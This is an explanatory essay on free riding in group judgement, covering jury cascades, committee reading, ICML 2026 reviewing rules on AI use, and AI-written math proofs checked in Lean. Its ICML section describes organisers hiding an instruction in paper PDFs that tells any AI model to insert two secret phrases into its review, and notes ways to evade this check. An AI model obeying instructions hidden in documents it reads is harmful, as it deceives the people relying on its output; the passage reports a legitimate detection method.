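Someone who copies the majority resembles an ordinary free rider, because they benefit from other people's judgement and contribute none. But in the community of 20 people who could evaluate each other's reasoning, each person did better by not evaluating, no matter what the others did, which made it a *dominant strategy*. List and Pettit point out that copying is not a dominant strategy, because it helps only if some of the other jurors have judged for themselves. If the others have all ignored the evidence and are each voting for whatever they expect the rest to say, their majority is no better than a coin toss. A juror who wants to be right should then rely on their own judgement, which is right 60% of the time.

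They also write that a juror who knew the majority came from a cascade would have no reason to go along with it. This seems too strong. A cascade that began with two jurors agreeing has two independent judgements behind it, and a later juror who disagrees has only one. Given all three judgements, the majority's answer has a 60% chance of being right and the juror's own has 40%. A juror who cares only about being right should therefore join the cascade even while knowing how it started. Teaching jurors about cascades would keep them from being too confident in the result, but they might still copy the majority.

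*The Independence Thesis in Practice* (Rich and Liu 2024) compares cascades to the prisoner's dilemma, with jurors who stick to their own evidence as the cooperators. In the jury of 101, each juror from the third onwards is right 64.8% of the time by copying and would be right 60% of the time if all of them voted independently, so jurors who cared only about their own records would be happy with the cascade. Jurors face a dilemma only if they also want the jury to be right, since the cascade lowers its accuracy from 98% to 64.8%, while each juror's own vote has only a tiny effect on the verdict.

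Sequences like this are probably more common outside courtrooms. Rich and Liu give the example of a restaurant that becomes much more popular than its rival because a few bogus reviews on a ratings website led people to try it first. AI agents that see each other's answers can also herd, although List and Pettit thought of copying as a human weakness. They imagined diagnostic machines that judged independently, so that the theorem would apply to them without difficulty.

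### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in a 1997 experiment. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark balls and one light ball. They picked an urn at random, and each student privately drew one ball from it and put it back. The students then guessed in turn which urn it was, hearing the earlier guesses but not the colours drawn. A correct guess earned 2 dollars. A student who relied only on their own draw was like a juror with p = 2/3. If the first two students guess the same urn, the third should guess it too, even after drawing a ball of the other colour.

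Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses were lopsided enough to start one. Anderson and Holt concluded that the theory explained the students' guesses rather well. Some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn, as expected, because two independent draws that agree point to the wrong urn one time in five.

Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, doubted that people followed each other for the right reasons. In their own experiment, they found little support for the idea that participants updated their beliefs as probability theory requires. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better.

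These results conflict less than they seem to, because people who trust their own draw can look like people who copy. In a cascade started by two agreeing draws, each later student has a 60% chance of drawing a ball that matches the leading guess, and will then make the same guess whether they copy or trust their own draw. Only the guesses of the other 40% show whether students copy, and some of them seem to copy while others do not. A student who guesses at random for 2 dollars a time may also behave differently from a juror who will have to explain a verdict to the others.

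Economists have generally treated people who refuse to join a cascade as irrational, even though their refusal helps everyone else. Rich and Liu are suspicious of this explanation because it would be quite a coincidence if people's mistakes were regularly what their group needed. They recommend looking for reasons that would make the behaviour sensible, as biologists and economists did when they wondered why people so rarely steal even when they could get away with it. One possible reason is that jurors who will sit together again may stop asking for the opinion of somebody who always votes last and always agrees. But this needs testing, and a student who trusts a ball they have seen more than a guess they have heard may just be bad at probability.

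### Leaving the files unread

Jurors who copy the majority have at least formed their own judgements, but on many committees the problem is that forming a judgement takes work. List and Pettit describe a large committee that has to choose the winner of a prize. All the members want the best candidate to win, but judging independently means reading the submissions, and each would prefer that the others did it. List and Pettit think this is closer to classical free riding than the jurors' copying is.

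An invented example shows when it becomes a true prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there are two candidates, and choosing the better one is worth 100 to each member. A member who reads the files, at a cost of 1, votes correctly 60% of the time. One who does not read them tosses a coin. Reading therefore improves a vote by ten percentage points, but the vote affects the decision only if the other members are evenly split. The gain from reading is

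100 × 0.1 × (chance that the others are evenly split).

In a committee of 11, the chance of an even split among the other ten is about 20% if they have all read the files and 25% if none of them has. In a committee of 101, it is 1% or 8%. This gives the following gains, before subtracting the cost of 1:

| Members | Gain from reading if all the others read | Gain from reading if nobody else does | Best choice |
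|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Read |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Do not read |

In the committee of 11, everyone reads and the better candidate wins 75% of the time. In the committee of 101, nobody reads and the better candidate wins half the time, although that would rise to 98% if every member gave up 1 unit of payoff to read. Not reading is a dominant strategy here, unlike copying. When everyone else in the large committee reads, a member who also reads gains only 0.1 in return, but adds about 10 to the committee's total payoff.

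List and Pettit think this situation is possible but probably less common than copying. They compare it to rational ignorance in elections, where a voter who is very unlikely to decide the result may see little point in studying the candidates. The situation may be more common than they suggest in large committees with thick files, since reading takes an evening and nobody can easily tell who has done it. But some members enjoy reading submissions, and others would be ashamed to vote without reading them.

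Much of the loss in accuracy comes from members who toss a coin instead of reading the files. If they abstained, a single reader would raise the committee's accuracy from 50% to 60%, worth 10 to that reader. At least one member would then have a good reason to read, as in the volunteer's dilemma. The committee could do even better by choosing 11 members to read and vote for everyone. That would cost 11 in total and give all 101 members a decision that is right 75% of the time. The other 90 would have to trust the 11 to do the reading, but each reader's vote would have a real chance of deciding the outcome.

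### Stubborn jurors and secret ballots

List and Pettit think human nature may provide some protection against copying. People may sincerely agree that their fellow jurors are as competent as they are, but if they then find that most of them disagree with their own verdict, they are likely to conclude that the others are less competent than they had thought. List and Pettit call this a "happy flaw". It is a flaw because we should not judge people's competence by whether they agree with us. List and Pettit quote Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that men "see their own wit to hand, and other men's at a distance".

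The flaw fits Huck and Oechssler's finding, but how much it helps depends on how many people have it. Suppose a jury votes aloud and starts with a wrong majority. A share s of the later jurors stick to their own judgement, which is right 60% of the time, and the rest follow the majority so far. While the majority is wrong, only the stubborn jurors can vote correctly. In a long sequence, they can be relied on to overturn it only if 0.6 × s is above 50%, which means that more than five in six of the later jurors must be stubborn. A smaller number can still help if others notice who they are. Somebody who votes against a large majority is clearly not copying it, so that vote should get the full weight of an independent judgement, while votes with the majority should get less.

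Stubbornness is also a disadvantage when jurors honestly discuss their views first. In that case they should give way to the majority, and a jury whose members cannot do so may never agree.

A more dependable remedy for copying is to have everyone vote secretly and at the same time, without first revealing which way they lean, so that nobody knows which majority to follow. List and Pettit would still allow some discussion, in which members mention considerations that others may have overlooked, whether or not they find them important themselves. In practice this requires some self-control, because a juror who keeps raising the same consideration reveals a leaning.

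Secrecy has other drawbacks. Jurors who cannot question each other's verdicts lose a chance to find mistakes in them. In a large committee, a secret ballot may also encourage members to leave the files unread, since each vote has little effect on the result and nobody has to defend theirs. And secrecy cannot help a scientific community, because its members publish their conclusions one after another over many years, so they always know roughly what the majority thinks before they commit themselves.

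Secrecy also doesn't help with a problem that Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer found in juries that must be unanimous to convict. As List and Pettit explain, a juror's vote makes a difference only if all the others vote "guilty". In a jury of 12 with p = 0.6, suppose the twelfth juror thinks the driver is innocent and the others vote as they privately judge. If the other 11 all vote "guilty", the evidence favours guilt by 11 judgements to one, which makes guilt about 98% likely. If any of them votes "not guilty", the driver goes free whatever the twelfth juror does. So the twelfth juror may as well vote "guilty" without knowing how anybody else has voted. If everyone reasoned like this, the jury would convict every defendant.

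Feddersen and Pesendorfer recommend requiring a large majority instead of unanimity. Under simple majority rule, the twelfth juror's argument is much weaker, because a vote then matters when the others are evenly divided, which gives a juror no reason to distrust their own judgement. But David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that voting sincerely is not always sensible even under simple majority rule, for instance when one verdict was much more likely than the other from the start.

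### Believing one thing and voting another

Skipper, in *Wise Groups and Humble Persons*, suggests that people could learn from each other and still vote independently. He imagines a game show in which two teams of 99 answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote. On each team, the captain is right 80% of the time and the other 98 members are each right 60% of the time. Everyone sees the captain's answer before voting. Members of the first team sensibly trust the captain more than themselves and all copy the captain's answer, so the team is right 80% of the time. Members of the second team stubbornly ignore the captain, and their team is right about 98% of the time.

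Skipper suggests a way for the team to win without its members having to be so unreasonable. The humble members would believe the captain but vote for the answer they would have given otherwise. Their own beliefs would then be more accurate, and so would the team's answer.

Copying can still help a group if the person being copied is accurate enough. If the captain is right 90% of the time and the other members only 55%, a team that copies the captain is right 90% of the time, compared with about 86% for a team that votes independently. With the other members at 55%, copying becomes the better choice once the captain's accuracy reaches about 86%. Skipper also imagines 100 voters, each right 55% of the time, divided into pairs that each have their own adviser, who is right 90% of the time. If the voters ignore the advisers, the group is right about 82% of the time. If they follow them, it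 is right 99.9% of the time, because there are still 50 independent opinions. His rule is that voters should disregard a piece of testimony only when the loss of independence would hurt the group more than the gain in individual accuracy would help it.

The rule makes sense for a team that wins or loses together, although members would need some idea of how reliable everyone is. It does not remove the temptation in a jury whose members want good personal records, because following Skipper means voting for answers they think are probably wrong. Someone who has already heard the captain may also find it hard to remember, or admit, what they would have said. Members could avoid this by writing down an answer before the captain speaks.

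### Holding on to an opinion for the sake of the debate

People contribute more than votes to a group. Matheson's *Disagreement and the Ethics of Belief* describes an experiment in which David Moshman and Molly Geil gave people the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9.4% of people who worked alone solved it, compared with 70% of groups that worked on it together and 80% of groups whose members first tried it alone.

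The groups must have done well because somebody explained the right answer and the others could see that it was right. Condorcet's theorem cannot explain their success. If each person has a 9.4% chance of finding the solution, a majority of three independent people will vote for it about 2.5% of the time, so voting would have made the groups do worse than one person alone.

Disagreement appears to help in such discussions. Matheson cites evidence that people look for arguments in favour of what they already believe and are better at finding flaws in what they reject. A group with members on both sides is therefore more likely to notice the flaws in each position. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 135 groups of three chose between four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and the best candidate stood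 out only when the group put it all together. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that disagreed at the start did better, even when no member had initially preferred the best candidate.

This leads to another kind of free riding. In *Epistemic Free Riding*, Dunn argues that a group can often be worse off when each member believes what is best for that member to believe. Talbot (2018) explains why in *Epistemic Consequentialism*, a review of the book containing Dunn's chapter. Groups reach better conclusions if their members hold fast to their initial opinions and argue before making up their minds. But each member's beliefs will be more accurate over time if that member becomes less confident before the debate starts.

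Suppose a group of five is divided, and a member who started out 90% confident should drop to 50% after learning that equally good judges disagree. A common way to score inaccuracy is to square the gap between a person's confidence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. At 50% confidence, the penalty is 0.25 whichever side is right. At 90%, it is 0.01 if the member is right and 0.81 if the member is wrong, or 0.41 on average. Staying at 90% therefore adds 0.16 to the member's average penalty while the debate lasts. If it improves the debate enough to reduce everyone's later penalty by 0.05, the group's total penalty falls by 0.25, which is more than the 0.16 added. But the member's own later penalty falls by only 0.05, so the member would have done better to give way and let the others argue.

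Matheson replies to a related paper in which Dunn used the research on groups against the view that people should give equal weight to their peers' opinions. According to Matheson, that view concerns what it is rational to believe now, while the research concerns what will bring people closer to the truth in the long run, so both can be correct. This seems right, but it does not remove the free-rider problem. In the calculation, the member who keeps their own opinion is less accurate even in the long run, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

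People seem to argue less well for positions that are not their own, so a group may lose some of the benefit of disagreement if its members avoid false confidence by defending views they no longer hold. Matheson reports an earlier study by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and others in which groups with genuine disagreement did better than groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Skipper's idea of separating votes from beliefs avoids this problem because a vote counts the same whether or not the voter believes it.

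With little effort, a chair can still ask all the members to send in a verdict and a page of reasons before the first meeting. Members then have no majority to copy when they first judge the case, and they can discuss it freely afterwards. This order worked best in Moshman and Geil's experiment. Having to write a page of reasons also makes it harder to vote without opening the files. But the chair has to read the pages, because someone who has only skimmed the files can usually fill one with remarks that would apply to any candidate.

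## Peer review at a machine learning conference in 2026

Computer science conferences publish full papers and often carry as much prestige as journals. Their reviewers have to give written reasons for their judgments, but by 2026 an AI model could write these for a reviewer who had only skimmed the paper.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026). About four reviewers read each paper, scored it from 1 to 6 and described its strengths and weaknesses. An *area chair*, a more senior researcher, then led the reviewers' discussion and recommended a decision. ICML had about one area chair for every 14 papers, so area chairs had to trust much of what reviewers wrote without checking it. The conference accepted 26.6% of the papers.

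### Why reviewers are tempted to skim

Every author wants careful reviews, but nobody reviews their own paper. Suppose that each researcher submits one paper, receives four reviews and writes four. A careful review takes four hours longer to write than a careless one, and saves the paper's authors ten hours of work by telling them what to fix. If everyone is careful, each researcher gains 40 hours and spends 16, for a net gain of 24. A researcher who skims while the others read carefully keeps all 40. Skimming saves a researcher 16 hours whatever the others do, but if everyone skims, nobody gains anything.

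The temptation to free-ride is stronger here than in the community of 20 people who evaluated each other's reasoning, because those evaluators got a small share of the benefit they produced. But reviewers have other motives. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 307 reviewers at a human-computer interaction conference, who mainly wanted to encourage good research, give something back and find out about new work. These motives probably explain why many people write careful reviews without pay, though they are harder to sustain for the sixth paper than for the first.

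### Reviewing as the price of submitting

ICML requires authors to review in return for having their own work reviewed. Under the 2026 rules, which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues set out in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, each paper needed a *reciprocal reviewer* nominated from among its authors. Anyone who submitted four or more papers had to review or take another role at the conference. There were some exemptions, and reviewers had to have been a main author of at least two published papers. ICML aimed to give each reviewer five or six papers and did not let anyone take fewer. The top 25% of reviewers got free registration. Reviewers who neglected their duties could have every paper they had submitted rejected, according to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*.

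The rule makes reviewing partly excludable, since authors who could supply a reviewer but refuse cannot get reviews. It works less well when none of a paper's authors is qualified to review. About 20% of the 2026 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had no reciprocal reviewer, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). For 2027, ICLR limited each author to one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors.

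Reviews are also much easier to count than to judge. Zhong (2026), in *Position*, argues that people who have to review will do the minimum that keeps their own papers safe, and calls a rule that conscripts every eligible author a "slow-acting poison". He offers little data for this, and ICML's rule is milder because most teams can choose who reviews. But the incentive is clear enough in the example, where a reciprocal rule makes sure that everyone writes four reviews, but everyone can still save 16 hours by writing them badly. Bad reviews used to be easy to spot because they were short, but an AI model can now produce a long and fluent one in a minute.

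### Two policies on AI help

ICML banned AI models from reviewing in 2025. Before the 2026 conference, its organisers surveyed past reviewers and found them divided, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*. About 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to be able to use AI. Only 74 people answered the survey that produced these figures, but it was enough to persuade the organisers that a single rule would alienate many reviewers. They therefore adopted two:

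- Policy A banned AI models at every stage of reviewing, apart from accidental use through tools such as search engines and spelling checkers.
- Policy B let reviewers use AI models to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text. They could not ask a model for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, for questions to put to the authors, or for a draft of the review.

Under both policies, reviewers were responsible for everything in their reviews.

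Authors could insist on Policy A, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. ICML required any of these authors who also reviewed to be willing to follow Policy A themselves, so nobody could demand unaided reviews while using AI to write their own. Among reviewers, 16% preferred Policy A, 34% preferred Policy B and 50% would accept either. The organisers assigned about 63% of reviewers to Policy A. Most of these reviewers had said they would accept either policy, and none had strongly preferred Policy B.

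### Hidden phrases in the papers

The organisers then tested whether the Policy A reviewers had kept their word, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues recount in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. For each paper, they picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any AI model to include both in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the paper and pasted the model's answer into the review form would usually paste the phrases too. The organisers searched every review for its paper's two phrases, and a person checked each match in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and mentioned it.

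The method came from Rao, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, and it does not depend on guessing what AI prose looks like. Someone who has not seen the phrases can only include them by luck. Suppose, for illustration, that a human-written review happens to contain ten of the 170,000 phrases. The chance that both of the paper's phrases are among them is

(10 × 9) / (170,000 × 169,999),

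or about one in 320 million. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews under Policy A, the chance of even one false match would be about one in 6,000. The organisers' own figure was one in 10,000.

They reported four numbers, which are easy to mix up:

| What the organisers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Policy A reviews that contained the phrases | 795 |
| People who wrote those reviews | 506 |
| Those people who were reciprocal reviewers for a paper still in the running | 398 |
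| Papers that ICML rejected as a result | 497 |

There are fewer people than reviews because some people broke the rule more than once. Of the 506 people, 108 were not the reciprocal reviewer for any active submission, so they had no paper to lose under this penalty. The other 398 were the reciprocal reviewers for 497 papers, because several papers can name the same person. The organisers' announcement first mistakenly described all 506 as reciprocal reviewers, and they corrected it on 26 March.

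The 795 reviews were about 1.5% of those under Policy A and 1% of all reviews, and the 497 papers were about 2% of all submissions. ICML *desk-rejected* these papers, meaning it rejected them without regard to their merit. It also deleted the 795 reviews, so some area chairs had to look for replacements. ICML deleted every review by the 51 people who had used AI in more than half of their reviews, and removed them from the reviewer pool.

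The penalty also fell on co-authors who had done nothing wrong. This gives a team a reason to nominate someone conscientious and to ask how the reviewing is going, though it seems harsh. The organisers had also searched every review, so the threat did not depend on whether a reader found it worthwhile to look, as it does in the inspection game.

### What the hidden phrases could not detect

Agarwal and colleagues admit that the method was easy to evade and that people knew about it for almost the entire review period. A reviewer could remove the instruction or reword the model's answer. A model could also fail to follow the instruction, though most models followed it more than 80% of the time in tests before the deadline. The organisers thought they might have caught only the most careless reviewers.

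Kim and colleagues' anonymous survey after the conference suggests that the hidden phrases missed most of the reviewers who broke the rule against using AI. The survey left out people whom ICML had already caught, yet 22.5% of the 732 respondents under Policy A said they had used an AI model. The 506 people caught were about 4.5% of Policy A reviewers, so if the respondents were typical, the hidden phrases caught about one in six of those who broke the rule. Many of the others may have used AI only to polish their wording, which was the most common use among respondents as a whole. People who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful uses often blamed their workload or said they were unsure where the limits were.

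The same search found the phrases in 2.9% of reviews under Policy B, almost twice the rate under Policy A. ICML did not punish these reviewers, some of whom may only have asked a model to polish what they had written. The rate may have been lower under Policy A because the ban discouraged copying, or because people who wanted to use AI chose Policy B.

The phrases also do not show that a review was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues say they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A reviewer gives an area chair two kinds of testimony. One is about the paper, for instance that an experiment lacks a proper comparison. The other, usually unspoken, is that the reviewer formed this view in the way they had agreed to. ICML showed that 506 people had broken their promise about how they would review. It did not test their claims about the papers, and an AI-written complaint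 about a missing comparison may be correct. The test would also have missed a reviewer who read only the abstract and wrote three vague paragraphs without AI.

Breaking the promise still matters. An area chair with 14 papers believes a criticism largely because they assume a competent person has read the paper. Without that assumption, they have to check the criticism against the paper.

### The case for AI help, and the case against

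Supporters of AI help can point out that human reviewers miss a lot. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw planted in a paper. GPT-4, now several generations old, could find certain planted flaws. In a pilot at AAAI-26, another large AI conference, an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, and its reviews were clearly labelled. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which authors and committee members preferred these reviews to human ones for technical accuracy. The survey measured opinions, not how many errors each kind of review found, but authors do know their own papers well.

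Help with wording also matters to people who write in a second language. In ICML's surveys before the conference, about 40% of respondents said that a ban on AI writing help would hamper them and might lead them to stop reviewing. Faster checking also reduces free-riding, because reviewers save less time by skimming. If AI cut the extra work of a careful review from four hours to half an hour, a reviewer in the example would save only two hours by skimming all four papers, instead of 16.

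AI also makes it easier to fake a careful review. Opponents add that authors can ask a model for criticism before they submit, so they learn little when a reviewer sends them the same thing. Some of the reviewers Kim and colleagues surveyed objected to giving unpublished work to outside companies. Others thought they owed authors an independent opinion, and one respondent who had used AI admitted to sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

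The economist Alex Imas has also objected that checking the quality of an AI review takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. This is a serious objection to using a model to judge whether a paper is original or important. It is weaker for a specific claim, such as that equation 7 has the wrong sign, which a reviewer can check in a few minutes. Policy B's restrictions were slightly odd in this respect. Reviewers could rely on a model's explanation of the paper, where a mistake could easily go unnoticed, but could not ask it for weaknesses that they could then check.

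In ICML's randomised experiment, the choice of policy made little difference. Among papers whose authors allowed Policy B, the organisers moved a random 10% to Policy A. Kim and colleagues report that ICML accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the others, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32. Papers under Policy B got reviews that were about 7% longer and that area chairs rated very slightly higher. When the organisers instead randomised reviewers and compared reviews of the same paper, the difference in ratings disappeared.

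The experiment cannot rule out that using AI moves a score by about half a point in either direction, because many people ignored their assigned policy. A commercial detector classed 48% of reviews by people randomly assigned to Policy A as human-written, compared with 35% for Policy B. By that estimate, the policy changed how people wrote only about 13 in every 100 reviews, so the effect on those reviews could be nearly eight times the average effect. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) designed a 2026 experiment that should measure AI use more directly. Reviewers who consent work unaided on some papers and can use a built-in AI model on others, and NeurIPS logs what they ask it.

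A model can also check reviews instead of papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes an AI system that gave feedback on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews at ICLR 2025, about half of the total. According to Kim and colleagues, 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who did not know which version they were reading found them more informative. This use seems promising because reviewers still have to read the paper and the system challenges vague complaints. However, it depends on reviewers being willing to do more work, and most of those who received feedback changed nothing.

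### How ICLR responded

ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI for its 2026 conference, but required them to disclose it and held them responsible for the result. In November 2025, Bradley Emi of Pangram, a company that sells AI detectors, analysed the reviews, which ICLR makes public. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) classed 15,899 of them as fully AI-written and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a control, Emi ran the detector on ICLR's 2022 reviews, and it classed none of them as fully AI-written. Pangram has an interest in reporting a large number, but the control is good evidence that its detector rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing.

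The 21% and ICML's 1.5% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that ICML's reviewers were more honest. Emi's detector detects AI prose in all reviews, including those by people who were allowed to use AI if they disclosed it. ICML's phrases identify only people who copied a model's answer after agreeing not to use one. Kim and colleagues ran a Pangram detector on samples of ICML's reviews and found plenty of AI text there too.

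Emi also found that AI-written reviews gave higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews. That may be right, but reviewers who care less might both use AI more and give higher scores. In ICML's experiment, letting reviewers use AI did not detectably raise scores, although the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

A day after Emi's analysis, ICLR warned that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. In the end it used detection more cautiously than ICML did. The organisers ran two AI detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-written. ICLR asked the area chairs to treat a flag as one possible sign of low quality, and said it would stop using reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews.

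ICML punished reviewers who broke a promise, even if their reviews were good. ICLR instead tried to punish bad reviews, regardless of how people had written them. ICLR's approach is closer to what authors need, but somebody has to decide which reviews are bad. That job fell to area chairs, who are also unpaid and busy and have much the same reasons to skim as reviewers do. ICML's approach needed little judgement, so the organisers could apply it to tens of thousands of reviews.

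### What a review is worth as testimony

Long before reviewers had AI models, NeurIPS measured how far a paper's fate depends on who reviews it. In 2014, the organisers sent 170 of their 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, as *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes. The committees disagreed about 26% of the papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger version from 2021 with 882 papers:

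| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee did not accept | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%, so the real ones did better than chance, but not by much. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. Rejection was more consistent, since a paper that one committee rejected had only about a 15% chance of being accepted by the other.

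The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. On 24 papers, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. An author who receives three matching reviews may therefore feel more certain of the verdict than they should.

Some of this disagreement is probably about taste. Co-authors who ranked papers they had written together disagreed about a third of the time, even though they had almost certainly read them. Acceptance is fair evidence that other experts would find a paper interesting, but weaker evidence that it is correct, because two committees can agree without either noticing a mistake, as the 78 reviews that missed the planted flaw suggest.

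Disagreement is also useful when reviewers notice different problems. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used an AI model to extract every criticism from conference reviews and match those that raised the same problem. The overlap between two reviews was the number of problems they shared divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, this overlap rose from 12.0% in reviews for the 2026 conference to 21.3% in reviews for 2027. A third review added 6.1 problems that the first two had not raised in 2026, and 5.5 in 2027.

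Reviewers of the same paper still mostly say different things, so the loss so far is modest. But their reviews overlap more than they used to, and AI seems to be part of the reason. In 2026 and 2027, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs for the same paper. Gusev does not claim that AI caused the rise, and overlap also grew among unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%, though some of those reviewers may have used AI undetected. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) also reports that AI reviews vary less than human ones. An area chair who sees the same complaint in two reviews will naturally treat it as confirmed, but if both reviewers got it from the same model, the second review adds almost no evidence for it.

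### Fewer papers or better rewards

One remedy is to give reviewers less to read. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026) treats reviewing as a public goods problem in which every scientist wants better reviews but no single author can noticeably reduce the burden. In its thought experiment, authors can volunteer for a lottery that rejects some papers at random before review. Authors with weak papers have little to lose by entering, and reviewers can then judge the remaining papers more accurately. In the model, authors volunteer if they care enough about the quality of what they read. The lottery achieves more than 80% of the possible improvement when authors give 10% of the weight to their own publications, but almost none when they give 90%.

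These results depend on accuracy being extremely sensitive to workload. In Tang and colleagues' main setting, the random error in scores is proportional to the eighth power of the share of papers that reach review, so removing 10% of papers would cut the error by 57% (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The NeurIPS experiments give some reason to doubt that accuracy is this sensitive. The committees disagreed no more often in 2021 than in 2014, even though submissions had grown more than fivefold, but the number of reviewers had grown too.

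Zhong would rather reward good reviewing. He thinks desk rejection is too harsh for anything but blatant offences, and notes that another conference, CVPR, rejected only 19 papers when it used this penalty against irresponsible reviewers in 2025. He proposes points that researchers could earn and redeem across conferences. A standard review might earn one point and an outstanding one three more. Reviewers could redeem five points to skip an assignment, or 100 for free registration.

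This would give reviewers a reason to do more than the minimum, as long as someone could tell which reviews were outstanding. Area chairs' ratings could be used for this, but they partly reflect length. At ICML, an extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rating about 0.2 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Longer reviews may often be better, but Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that the experimenters had padded without adding anything useful. A reviewer who wanted points could use an AI model to pad their reviews.

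## Mathematical proofs by AI, and who checks them

A mathematical proof should be easier to judge than a conference paper, because a trained reader can check every step without repeating an experiment. But readers of proofs skip steps too. In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014), who had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, described two of his own mistakes that survived for years.

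One mistake was in a paper Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93. He and two colleagues relied on it in their work on motivic cohomology, a tool for studying the shapes that polynomial equations describe. Several groups of mathematicians went through the paper in seminars and used it in their own research. In 1999–2000, Voevodsky gave lectures at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma, an intermediate result, had a mistake he could not fix. He proved a weaker lemma that was good enough for every application, and published the correction in 2006.

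Voevodsky's other mistake was in a 1989 paper with Mikhail Kapranov. In 1998, Carlos Simpson argued that its main result could not be true, but he could not say which step was wrong, so the mistake might have been his. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already convinced each other that a similar objection did not apply, and Voevodsky went on believing the result until the autumn of 2013. Other mathematicians avoided using it, but nobody challenged Voevodsky or Kapranov, who both had strong reputations by then.

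Voevodsky concluded that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it is hard to follow, comes from an author they trust and looks like arguments they know to be correct. We would expect this if readers check only when c < p × L. A difficult argument raises c because it takes more effort to check, and a trusted author and a familiar method lower readers' estimate of p. Because readers all base that estimate on the same reputation, they all skip the same steps. Each seminar group could also assume that an earlier one would have found any mistake.

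Authors can check their own work, but that takes a lot of work too. Voevodsky thought that a mathematician's work was 5% insight and 95% checking, and that more original ideas needed more checking, according to *Univalent Foundations*, the Institute for Advanced Study's notice for one of his lectures. He decided that computers would have to do the checking.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

By 2026, AI models could write proofs much faster than people could read them. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given the model (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, wrote that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI's *Sharing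 AI progress in mathematics* estimated that an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing.

About 45% of the papers came with some code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Xena is a blog about Lean run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised the error had spread to other papers and that he expected people to find more.

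None of the three papers had Lean code, but this is very weak evidence that the code works. About 55% of all the papers had no code, so even if errors were equally common with and without it, a single error would have had a 55% chance of being in a paper without code. The way a proof checker works is a much better reason to trust it.

### How a proof checker works

To use Lean, someone has to write the theorem and its proof in a formal language. The *kernel*, a small program inside Lean, then tests whether each step follows by one of a fixed set of rules, regardless of who wrote the proof. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

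Here is a small theorem in Lean, with its proof on the last line:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (m n a b : Nat)
    (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c :=
  ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

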